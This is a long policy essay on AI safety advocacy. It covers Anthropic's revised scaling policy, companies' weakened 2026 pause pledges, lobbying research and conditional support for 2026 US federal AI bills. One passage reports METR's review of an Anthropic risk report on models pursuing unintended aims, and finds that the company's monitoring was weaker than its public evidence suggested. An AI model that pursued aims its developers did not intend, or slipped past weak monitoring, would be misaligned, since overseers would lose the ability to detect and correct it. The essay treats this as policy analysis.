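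They also describe a drawback of the change. By pausing, a leading company would have shown the world that it thought the danger serious, and might have pushed governments to act. A report that finds the risk unacceptable while the company carries on is unlikely to have that effect. They add that if Anthropic sees collective action as the problem, it should campaign harder for regulation.

The argument from competition is the weakest part of Anthropic's case that it had learned something since 2023. The company already had competitors when it made the promise, and Campos and Control AI both told it what competition would do. Its points about unclear tests and slow governments are stronger, because the policy's supporters in 2023 had expected more progress on both. The critics have not shown that a pause by Anthropic alone would have made the world safer. Someone who backed the policy in 2023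 because they believed such a pause would make the world safer has more cause to feel misled than someone who backed it as a step towards law.

Campos had asked companies to publish the measures they thought would be sufficient separately from those they would take alone, and to promise the stronger measures if every other large developer did the same. Version 3.0 does the first and comes close to the second, but it also drops Anthropic's unilateral promise.

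### Other companies' pledges in 2026

Other companies retreated too. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. The panel gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+, and recommended that it restore its commitment to pause.

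The panel's judgements are not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. This matters more for the grades than for the finding about pledges, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new policies.

Anthropic's February decision may not have caused the other companies' decisions, though Williams and Freund feared that companies would use it as an excuse. OpenAI had added an exception for rivals to its policy ten months earlier, in April 2025, although Anthropic had broadened its own before that. The companies faced the same competition and may have reached the same conclusion separately.

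The index also found that most of the large American companies had published fuller safety frameworks, but these still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who could stop a release. In 2023, Campos asked for evidence that such policies become more ambitious over a few years. The policies have become longer and cover more kinds of risk, but the promise that mattered most to many of their supporters has become weaker.

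The consensus Karnofsky hoped for on conditional pauses did appear, but in an unexpected form. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. According to the index, however, these statements apply only if leading companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. This differs from the 2023 condition for a pause, which was that a company's own model had become too dangerous for its safeguards.

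### Behaviour, law and the experts' part

There is fairly good evidence that the policies changed what companies did. Anthropic says it built better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons in order to meet its ASL-3 standard. That is the company's own account, and it might have built some filters anyway to avoid a scandal. But it also says it applied safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had crossed the threshold. The filters cost it money and occasionally annoy customers, and it would have had less reason to apply them in that case without a written threshold.

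Anthropic said the cost of these safeguards was reasonable. The company removed its promise to pause before reaching the levels where pausing might have been ruinous, so nobody knows whether it would have kept the promise. Companies can also slow down without having promised to, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next training run in November 2026. The safest estimate is that the policies made companies take precautions they could afford. A researcher judging a new policy should give little credit to a promise that would become very expensive to keep just when it was needed.

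It is much harder to say whether the policies delayed stronger laws. California's legislature still passed SB 1047 less than a year after Anthropic published the first such policy, and Newsom vetoed the bill on other grounds. Laws based on company policies followed. This counts against the simplest form of the critics' fear, that governments would see the policies and do nothing. But legislators might have written stricter laws if companies had not offered them a ready-made model, and there is no comparable country without company policies against which to check this.

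The effect of experts' support is the least certain, partly because some of them did much more than endorse the policies. Christiano and ARC Evals designed the framework, and Anthropic said when announcing its 2023 policy that ARC Evals' expertise was instrumental in designing its tests. Without them, Anthropic might have had no such policy, or a worse one. But Christiano, Karnofsky and Hubinger wrote their posts after Anthropic had published its policy, and there is no good evidence that the posts persuaded another company to adopt such a policy or a legislator to copy it.

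The opponents claim a clearer success. Control AI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* credits the group with keeping support for scaling policies out of the communiqué of the November 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, but offers no independent evidence that the campaign was the cause. Even if it was, the success was brief, because six months later companies promised in the Seoul commitments to publish very similar policies.

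Karnofsky later joined Anthropic and led the work on version 3.0, which removed the kind of conditional pause he had supported in 2023. Readers can attribute this to his conflict of interest or to what he learned in between, and his disclosure at least lets them consider both. He, Christiano and METR had also said from the start that company policies could not replace regulation. This advice still held after Anthropic withdrew its promise, and legislators who had listened to it had no reason to think the promise made a law unnecessary.

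## Choosing between work inside and pressure from outside

During the 2023 debate over company safety policies, Hubinger worked for Anthropic, ARC Evals helped it from outside, and Control AI campaigned against the whole approach. Where a researcher works affects how she can respond when asked for her support. An employee may be able to change a policy before anyone else sees it, but may find it awkward to call the finished version inadequate. A campaigner can criticize it freely, though usually after the company has settled the text.

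### What each route offers

An insider's main advantage is information. A safety researcher at an AI company can test an unreleased model and hear engineers admit that a safeguard doesn't work. She may also control part of the technology, such as the filter that blocks requests for help with weapons or the test that shows whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. And she can object while changing the plan still takes only an afternoon, whereas the same change after launch might lose the company customers.

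An outsider doesn't need a communications department's permission to speak, and usually has no stake in the company. She can also increase the pressure to act by telling voters which legislators blocked a bill or telling customers what a company left out of its safety report.

Outsiders have interests too, since AI campaign groups need to keep their members and donors. *Balancing Inside and Outside Lobbying*, which draws on interviews with 232 lobbyists at international conferences, treats public campaigning partly as a way for organisations to keep themselves going. *Interest Group Strategies* (Binderkrantz, 2005) surveyed all of Denmark's national interest groups and found that public campaigning was most intense among groups devoted to a cause and groups competing for members.

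### Why the results are hard to compare

Suppose a safety researcher persuades her company to drop a feature that would have helped criminals. The harm never happens, so newspapers have nothing to report. If she fails and the feature does harm, everyone learns that the company's safety team didn't prevent it. The public record therefore contains too few of the insiders' successes. But insiders can also exaggerate their influence, because outsiders can't check a claim that things would have been worse without them.

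Campaigners work in public and need results to show their supporters, so they have a reason to take credit for changes that had other causes. This makes Control AI's claim about the 2023 summit communiqué hard to assess. Asking employees about their experience is also unreliable, because those who find inside work futile tend to leave, and those who remain are more likely to think it worthwhile or to need the salary.

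Researchers who study lobbying have the same difficulty. In *Interest group success in the European Union*, Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015) distinguish success, which means getting an outcome close to the one you wanted, from influence, which means helping to cause it, because a lobbyist can succeed through luck.

### Access and influence in lobbying research

Dür and colleagues compared the positions of 1,043 companies, associations and other groups on 112 disputed issues in European Union lawmaking. The final laws tended to move towards what citizen groups wanted and away from what business wanted, although earlier research cited in the study found that business groups have better access to EU institutions. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had often proposed new regulation, so citizen groups started with a powerful ally and might have won without lobbying. Business did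 better when an issue caused little conflict or when the European Parliament had a smaller role. The study covered only what happened after the Commission had made a proposal, so it left out any rules that companies had kept off the agenda.

Andreas Dür and Dirk De Bièvre studied nongovernmental organisations that the European Commission had invited into discussions of trade policy. *State-Society Relations in European Trade Policy*, a summary from the Mannheim research centre MZES, reports that these groups got access to policymakers but largely failed to change the outcome. It attributes this to their having little power to help or harm anyone's chances of re-election or reappointment. A safety researcher who attends every product meeting but can't delay a release may be in a similar position.

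Access is still worth having. *Rethinking Interest Group Access* (Binderkrantz and Hansen, 2025) describes it as an intermediate goal that makes influence easier and is often simpler to measure than power. Because access is simpler to measure, it is also tempting to count meetings as achievements.

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) describes a field experiment in a legislature in the American South that shows how little a meeting can achieve. A disabled veteran who had been an intern there and still attended caucus meetings briefed randomly chosen legislators on bills to help veterans, and managed to meet 22 of the 24 assigned to him. A member of the legislature's staff gave other legislators the same information. Legislators publicly backed a bill about 16% of the time without a briefing, 13.5% after the veteran's briefings and 26.7% after the staff member's.

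Some of the staff member's advantage came from chance differences in the bills he covered, and adjusting for these reduced it to about 4 percentage points. Three further experiments with professional lobbyists also found no effect, but they relied on emails and letters asking legislators for supportive tweets, and hardly any legislator posted one. Still, Camp and colleagues' results suggest that legislators trust facts more when they hear them from someone who works for them. A safety researcher may therefore achieve more by advising a legislative committee as a member of its staff than by visiting on behalf of a company or a campaign.

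Political scientists disagree about which organisations work inside and which apply pressure from outside. Andreas Dür and Gemma Mateo's book *Insiders versus Outsiders* (2016) explains European groups' strategies mainly by their type, with business favouring direct contact and citizen groups favouring public campaigns. Policy & Politics' *Challenging the insider outsider approach to advocacy* (2023) reports a study in which the type of organisation did not dictate the strategy. In Denmark, Binderkrantz found that most groups used both approaches, and that groups that did more of one tended to do more of the other. Public pressure therefore didn't generally make organisations lose their private contacts, or at least not enough of them to have to choose between the two.

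### When radicals help moderates

An outsider who goes further than her colleagues might make them look reasonable, or she might discredit the whole cause. Researchers call either result a radical flank effect, a change in support for moderates caused by the presence of a more radical group.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments, one on animal rights with 1,116 participants and one on climate with 1,656. Participants read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate group whose description was the same for everyone. The experimenters randomly varied the first group's aims and tactics. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within a year. Its members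 either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged company property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

Average support for the moderate climate group, on a 100-point scale, was as follows.

| First group's tactics | First group had moderate aims | First group had radical aims |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful | 68.4 | 70.2 |
| Radical | 73.5 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics raised support for the moderates by about four points overall, while radical aims made no detectable difference. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics by the first group raised support for the moderates from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. But support for the first group itself fell from 3.94 to 2.99 when its tactics were radical, and from 4.46 to 2.53 when its aims were radical.

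Most AI researchers who reject weak measures have radical aims but ordinary tactics. A professor who writes an article demanding a ban on more powerful AI can't count on it to make an audit law look moderate by comparison. She may well be right to demand the ban, but she should do it because she thinks the ban is necessary. But the experiment measured the general public's opinions, and a legislator choosing between two bills might react differently.

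The design also favoured a positive result. Participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which made the contrast obvious, and no opponent told them the groups were really one. Later research has therefore looked at a real campaign. In November 2022, the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, analysed a survey of 1,415 people in Britain who answered the same questions before and after the blockade. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, according to an earlier report by Social Change Lab, which ran the survey.

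The UN climate summit COP27 took place at the same time and might explain that rise. The summit less easily explains why people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew more also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. Still, people who followed the news closely that fortnight may have both heard more about Just Stop Oil and warmed to environmental groups. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with more support for climate policies. If anything, the relationship was slightly negative, though this could have been chance. So Friends of the Earth may have gained supporters without bringing the policies it wanted any closer.

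Other experiments have had mixed results. The largest, reported in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, used a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. It found that extreme protests did not benefit a moderate group and reduced support for the activists and for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) covers two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. In these, disruptive protests could alienate people from the activists but did not reduce support for the wider movement. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, found that radicals increased support for moderates in a British experiment about university catering. In an American experiment about fracking, the radicals did not increase support for moderates and lost support themselves.

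The evidence that radical groups lose support is much stronger than the evidence that moderates gain it. An AI campaigner who blocks a company's entrance to help colleagues negotiating with it is fairly certain to lose support for their own group, and may not help the negotiators.

### Selling shares or voting them

Economists have studied Hirschman's choice between exit and voice among investors, who can sell a harmful company's shares or use them to vote for change. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) models a polluting company that does harm worth *h* and could become clean at a cost of *d*. Society gains from the change if *h* is greater than *d*. Some people care about others to a degree λ, which runs from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (valuing a stranger's welfare as much as their own).

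In simplified form, a shareholder who owns a fraction *s* of the company votes to make it clean if

λ(*h* − *d*) > *s*·*d*

The left side is the net gain to society, weighted by how much she cares, and the right side is her own loss. Suppose the change would prevent $100 million of harm and cost the company $60 million, and she owns a millionth of the company. She would lose $60 while society gained $40 million, so she votes for the change if λ is above 0.0000015, which almost any concern for others would satisfy. If most shareholders care that much, voting produces the best outcome for society.

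Selling shares works less well than voting them. It lowers the share price, which gives managers a reason to clean up, but investors who don't care about pollution buy some of the cheap shares and partly undo the effect. Only investors who care a good deal will sell, and the outcome falls short of the best one unless everyone cares significantly. Selling can also push a company to make a change that costs more than the harm it prevents. Broccardo and colleagues find selling more effective only when most investors are selfish, because a vote then achieves nothing.

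These results depend on the strong assumptions that shareholders get a binding vote, spread their money over many companies, and all know the size of the harm. But people disagree by orders of magnitude about the harm that AI might do. Voting is also useless where one person holds most of the votes. *Exit vs. Voice* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020) gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg at Facebook, now Meta.

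Employees resemble investors more closely when they leave than when they speak up. The economists consider worker boycotts conceptually similar to consumer boycotts. When a safety researcher resigns, the company can hire someone less worried, much as an indifferent investor buys the shares that a worried one sells. Her skills may be scarce, though, whereas shares are interchangeable. The comparison is weaker for speaking up, because employees usually have no binding vote on whether to release a model and may have much of their wealth in the company. With the numbers above, an employee who owned a thousandth of the company would lose $60,000 instead of $60.

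Employees can gain some say in a company's decisions by threatening to leave together. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit unless the board brought back Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed, and he returned within days. They were defending their leader and probably the value of their shares. Employees would be much harder to organise behind a demand that lowered that value.

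Investors can also make requests in private. *Active ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2015) uses the records of a large institutional investor that pressed American companies for environmental, social and governance changes from 1999 to 2009. The study covers 2,152 attempts at 613 companies, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Active Ownership* (2015), and about 18% of the attempts succeeded. A success took two or three approaches, according to TIAS's *Moskowitz winner 2012 the benefits of CSR engagement*, which describes an earlier version of the research. Companies were more likely to agree if they worried about their reputation and had the capacity to change, and collaboration among activists raised the success rate on environmental and social issues.

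Share returns were unusually good after successful requests but not after unsuccessful ones, possibly because companies agreed mainly to changes that were good for business. If so, an 18% success rate is probably too optimistic for a safety researcher who asks her employer to delay a profitable model.

The study could report a success rate only because the investor kept records of its failures. A safety researcher can keep similar records by writing down each change she asks for, what the company did, and whether it was planning to do so anyway. After a year, she will have better evidence of her influence than memory would give her, and she can compare it with what she expected when she took the job.

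### Should safety researchers work at AI companies?

People who favour working inside usually believe that the companies will build powerful AI whoever joins them. They want the people testing the models to be worried about the dangers, because if everyone who fears AI refuses to work on it, those who fear it least will build it. Engineers may take a danger more seriously when they hear about it over lunch from a colleague they respect. An employee can also keep a record of ignored warnings, and can become a whistleblower if the company does something reckless. She will already be there if a change of leadership or a serious accident makes the company more willing to listen.

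Critics answer that a safety team makes the company respectable, which can help it recruit idealistic engineers and argue to legislators that it needs no new rules. Safety work may also speed the company up, since methods that make a model reliably follow instructions also make it easier to sell. The critics' broadest charge is that Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI promising to put safety first, built another competitor in the AI race with the help of people who shared that aim. Anthropic's defenders reply that the company would have found money and staff without them.

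Neither side can prove what would have happened otherwise. Anthropic's weapons filters are a fairly clear benefit of having safety staff, but OpenAI reportedly neglected staff warnings before the Hugging Face break-in, which suggests that knowing about a danger is not enough to get it fixed. Forecasters expected even Anthropic's delay of a whole training run to postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days. One researcher's effect on the pace of progress is probably much smaller, which weakens the objection that she would speed AI up. It also means that she can't do much good merely by slowing her employer down for a week or two. Founding a company, or sending hundreds of engineers to one, could have a much larger effect.

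The argument about respectability is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on how good her work is. Working inside may also change her judgment. One person turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic partly to avoid signalling approval of its plans, and partly because he expected a stake to bias him in its favour. Both concerns apply at least as strongly to taking a job there. One Anthropic employee tried to guard against such bias by writing down, before joining, what would make them quit, and by ruling out their pay as a reason to stay.

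Insiders don't always have to keep quiet. Axios' 2026 article *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Hubinger, who by then led alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Jacob Coxon, a colleague who was leaving in protest. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. These statements are about as blunt as anything outsiders say. But both men are senior and hard to replace, so their openness is weak evidence that a junior employee could speak as freely, or that most of their colleagues agree with them.

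A company's lobbyists may work against what its researchers ask for. Alex Bores, a member of the New York Assembly, responded to the warnings by saying that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI, which had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI said it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents.

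Pachocki's warning can be sincere even if OpenAI lobbies against audits, since a chief scientist doesn't necessarily run the lobbying. A company may also oppose a state audit bill because it prefers a single federal rule. But a legislator who hears the warning may conclude that the company wants regulation and trust its lobbyist's advice about which clause to remove. Before accepting a job, a safety researcher should look up which bills the company has opposed and ask whether she could criticise those positions publicly. If she couldn't, her reputation may help the lobbyists more than her work helps the safety team.

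### Conditions for each route, and dividing the work

Private influence has worked best when the request required little sacrifice and the issue attracted little conflict. A lot of useful work inside an AI company fits this description, including harder tests, tighter control over who can copy a model, and a filter that slows the model slightly. Holding back a model that a competitor is about to match does not fit it. An insider also needs an effective way to say no, such as a signature that a release requires, rather than an advisory report that executives may ignore.

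Public pressure depends more on conditions outside the campaigner's control. *Lobbying strategies and success* (De Bruycker and Beyers, 2018) studied 78 EU policy proposals using media coverage and more than 200 interviews. Neither inside lobbying nor going public was better in general. Going public brought success when the lobbyist's position was popular in the media debate and when the lobbyist worked in a coalition. The AI Policy Institute's poll found that AI regulation is popular with American voters, but few voters have a view on which files an auditor may open. Dür and Mateo's book finds that business groups shape outcomes when the public is hard to mobilise, so AI companies are likely to do best on such details. An outside campaign may win an audit law that then loses much of its value in the drafting, unless someone with technical knowledge takes part.

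The European Parliament's rejection of the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) in 2012 shows how the two routes can work together. The treaty would have set stricter international standards for enforcing intellectual property rights, and business strongly supported it. A few citizen groups with little money started a campaign against it. Dür and Mateo (2014) found that as the public paid more attention, more groups joined, and decision makers turned against the treaty. Crespy and Parks add that opponents inside the Parliament had been building coalitions with digital rights groups, and that street protests then helped them change other members' positions. These opponents would probably have lost the vote without the protests, and the protesters needed them to turn public anger into a majority.

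An organisation can employ both a negotiator and a campaigner, as many Danish groups in effect do, but it is harder for one person to do both jobs. A company won't show a draft policy to a researcher who may attack it in a newspaper, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent her from using what she has seen. Researchers who share a goal can therefore do more if some work inside and others apply pressure from outside than if they all make the same choice.

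For an individual researcher, the most useful question is which role is short of people. If companies already employ most of the experts on testing models for biological risks, one more would add little there but a great deal to a legislature that has none. A company without such an expert may be the better place for her if it will let her delay a release. Her savings and temperament matter too, since someone who can't afford to lose a salary will find it hard to threaten to quit.

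Dividing the roles creates temptations for both insiders and outsiders. Insiders can win trust by calling the campaigners unreasonable, and Simpson and colleagues think moderates who distance themselves from radicals may gain more from the contrast. An insider can honestly criticise tactics she objects to, but if she also dismisses demands she privately thinks are right, legislators will take her dismissal as expert evidence against those demands. Outsiders may soften their criticism to protect friends at the company or keep their invitations to its private briefings. The researcher on the Safe Release Pledge's advisory board could press for outside testing there while a university colleague explains publicly why the pledge is inadequate. If a reporter asks her whether the colleague is right, she can decline to discuss the board's business, but she should not say he is wrong.

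## Stating conditions: partial support, amendments and minimum demands

A researcher who thinks a measure falls short can support it while saying what is missing, make her support depend on changes, or announce, before anyone has drafted the measure, what she would accept. Her wording affects how much the sponsor must concede to win her support and how easily the sponsor can misquote her.

| Form | How she might put it | What she can still bargain with | How it tends to fail |
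|---|---|---|---|
| Support with a stated shortfall | "I support this bill, which does nothing about loss of control." | Almost nothing on this text | The sponsor quotes only "I support this bill" |
| Support if amended | "I will support this bill if outsiders run the tests." | Her future support | The sponsor makes the cheap changes and claims her support anyway |
| Oppose unless amended | "I oppose this bill unless outsiders run the tests." | Her future support and an end to her opposition | People who want no law at all quote her opposition |
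| Dissenting report | "I agree with the panel's conclusion but not its reasons." | The threat to dissent, until the report comes out | Readers stop at the main report |
| Minimum demands | "Any bill must at least require outside tests." | Her support, before the sponsor has made promises to others | Signatories later back a bill that falls short |

Stating where a measure falls short is appropriate once nobody can change its text, as with the White House Accord on the day it was signed. At that point, the researcher can affect only what people think is still needed.

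While a text can still be changed, a researcher can have more leverage if she starts from opposition than from silence. Suppose a coalition's support would win a senator three votes for his bill, and its opposition would lose him four. The coalition wants a clause on outside audits that would lose him five votes. If it has been silent and offers support in return for the clause, he would gain three votes and lose five, so he refuses. If it already opposes the bill and offers to support it once the clause is in, he would gain seven and lose five, so he accepts. If it offers only to stop opposing the bill, he would gain four and lose five, so he refuses.

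Opposition is therefore the stronger position, but only if the senator believes the coalition would rather have no bill than this one. In the earlier calculation, *D* has to be negative. A researcher who thinks the bill is slightly better than nothing would be bluffing if she opposed it, and the senator may know her well enough to see that.

Minimum demands can instead be too vague. Organisations that agree on little else can usually agree to demand a "strong" measure, but almost any sponsor can claim to have met that demand.

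### Anthropic's letter on SB 1047

The best-known "support if amended" letter on AI is the one Anthropic sent in July 2024 to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the California Assembly's appropriations committee. It concerned SB 1047, a bill that would have regulated Anthropic itself. The bill at that point would have created a Frontier Model Division, a new state office to oversee developers, and let the attorney general penalise a developer for poor precautions before anything had gone wrong.

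Anthropic wanted the law to work mainly by deterrence. Companies would write their own safety plans, and if a catastrophe followed, a court would consider how good the plan had been when deciding whether the company was liable. Anthropic asked legislators to drop the new office, to limit enforcement before any harm to narrow circumstances, and to remove a requirement that cloud computing firms check the identity of very large customers.

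The committee amended the bill in August. It removed the Frontier Model Division and gave some of its work to an existing agency. For most violations, the attorney general could now seek penalties only if harm had occurred or was imminent. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. The bill kept the identity checks, the yearly outside audits and the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain of this.

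Critics in AI safety said Anthropic had weakened the bill, and they were right about enforcement. Penalties after a disaster do little to deter a company if the disaster might kill thousands of people and bankrupt the company. Those who said Anthropic had gutted the bill went too far, because the amended version still had duties that no state has since enacted.

The changes may have made the bill easier to pass, as Anthropic's defenders can argue, but the state senate had already passed a tougher version by 32 votes to 1, and Newsom vetoed the amended bill anyway. The bill's supporters gave up early enforcement and got a lukewarm letter in return, though Anthropic could fairly reply that it had not received everything it asked for. A sponsor who wants to avoid this outcome should ask at the start which changes would be enough for full support.

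### METR's agreement with Anthropic's conclusion

In October 2026, METR reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic and took a position close to a dissenting report. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

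A judge who agrees with a verdict but not with the court's reasoning can write a separate opinion, which matters because later courts rely on the reasoning. METR's reasons for agreeing that the risk is low matter in a similar way. If the risk is low because the models are limited, METR's agreement weakens as the models become more capable, and Anthropic can't apply it to a much stronger model. If METR had credited the safeguards, Anthropic could have cited the review for as long as the safeguards stayed in place.

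METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and concluded from them that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider without that access could not have corrected that impression. METR also keeps some bargaining power, because Anthropic will presumably want its later risk reports reviewed.

Someone may quote only half of the review. "METR agrees that the risk is low" would be true but misleading. A reviewer can make selective quotation harder by putting the reason first, as in "Because these models are still limited, the risk is probably low."

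### From the June draft to the July bill

Several of these forms appeared in responses to one proposal during the 2026 federal negotiations. Safety and consumer groups mostly criticized the Great American AI Act draft in June. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) quotes the consumer group's AI counsel, J.B. Branch, calling the draft "disastrous". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI also opposed it, but told Roll Call that to justify overriding state laws, a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts.

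Sponsors can check a draft against that condition, and this one did not clearly meet it. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of the draft with state laws, found that the draft's framework requirements closely tracked those the states already had. Residents of California, New York and Illinois would therefore have gained little from those requirements in return for three years without new state rules on AI development.

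Bullock had named the changes he needed to support the bill, mainly a narrower override and somewhat stronger federal powers. In late July the sponsors introduced a revised version as the FRONTIER Act. Two documents from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) and the *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*, show how much the text had changed in seven weeks.

| | June draft | July bill |
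|---|---|---|
| State rules overridden | Those "specifically regulating the development" of a model, for three years | Those on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, with no end date in the summary |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Power to stop a dangerous model | None | The commerce secretary may suspend it for up to 90 days at a time |
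| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None |

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a Canary Institute analysis that welcomes most of the changes, is also a source for the deadline and the last two rows. A new official would also license the organisations that assess the largest developers, which partly addresses the complaint that companies choose lenient auditors.

Bullock thus got his two main changes, but the bill lost its protection for whistleblowers, which he had already thought too thin. The sponsors may have kept only the parts of the draft that dealt with the Commerce Department. The time limit on the override seems to have gone as well. A researcher who had promised her support in return for a narrower override would have been committed to a bill that was worse in two other ways. Researchers are safer making their support depend on the whole final text as well as on the changes they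 request.

Most groups responded with partial support. Nat Purser of the auditing research group AVERI, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far but said she still wanted improvements. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Brad Carson's group, had flatly opposed the June draft's override. Its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) includes both praise and a demand for changes in the title, which makes it hard to quote one without the other.

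Canary's requests were the most precise. Its analysis noted that if a court struck down the federal duties, nothing in the bill would end its override of state law, so states might be unable to regulate while no federal rule applied. One added sentence would fix this. Canary also wanted officials to be able to lower the computing threshold that brings a developer under the law, because the bill only let them raise it. A sponsor can accept requests like these quickly, and anyone can later check whether the sponsor did.

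### Twenty groups set a minimum

In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were drafting an AI safety bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that people close to the talks saw it as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. The public could not read the draft, but AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on it. OpenAI's Chris Lehane urged Congress to prefer "meaningful action over policy perfection", the usual argument for accepting a half-measure.

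The talks were already in trouble. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had raised concerns. Stan described a dispute over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on the tests.

On September 16, twenty organisations and five individuals sent the Senate a letter, published by ARI (2026), stating their minimum terms. The organisations included AI safety groups such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and FAR.AI, as well as Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The signatories made three main demands.

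- The government, not the companies, should set binding and enforceable safety standards.
- Independent evaluators should examine advanced models, and companies should have no choice about it.
- Federal law should be a floor, leaving states free to add stricter rules.

The reported Senate draft would have let the government block unsafe models, which would have met much of the first demand. It would also have overridden state laws, which would have failed the third. The signatories had therefore given the senators a fairly clear answer on the draft, although it had not been published.

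The letter calls its terms a "minimum threshold", but the signatories did not say what they would do if a bill fell short of it. One of them, the technology policy group Public Knowledge, had already backed such a bill. According to another statement on Capitol Releases, it supported the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding audit duties. The two positions are compatible if Public Knowledge saw the House bill as a starting point, but a senator could reasonably wonder how firm the third demand was.

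The timing was also poor. On the day of the letter, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance of action before the November elections as essentially gone.

### The blocked bill and the November outline

By September 29 the Senate talks had stalled. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz said that the parties had no agreement and that a committee could take up a bill only after the election. Newsquawk, a financial news service, relayed a report from the Washington outlet Punchbowl that the three senators had been close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. This account is second-hand and relies on unnamed sources, but if it is right, one company's objections affected the bill more than the demands of twenty organisations did.

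Later on September 29, the Democrat Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a different bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The bill was the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards under the bill. The bill would also require developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security.

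Warner told the Senate that he had pared the bill down as far as possible. Cruz objected that it gave the board and the department too much authority. He also said that he wanted a role for "independent judges" and that a federal standard had to deal with the patchwork of state laws. Of the Senate proposals in circulation, Warner's was probably the closest to the coalition's first demand, and Cruz's complaint suggests that it left state laws alone. His objection doesn't show how a vote would have gone, since a single senator could block the bill. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported that the same procedure had failed two weeks earlier for a Republican, John Kennedy, whose AI Emergency Button Act was a separate "kill switch" bill.

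On November 19, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline for an AI safety bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It was the second bipartisan plan in the House, after the FRONTIER Act. An outline is a good target for minimum demands because its sponsors have probably not yet traded many clauses for votes. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors of all these proposals may soon be rewriting them anyway.

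### What the demands and the Accord changed

The override in the House bill is the clearest sign that demands changed a text. Critics attacked its breadth in June, and by July the sponsors had cut it to three subjects. The sponsors say they narrowed it after seven weeks of comments. They may have started with a broad clause so that they could give some of it up, but that tactic would still have depended on someone objecting.

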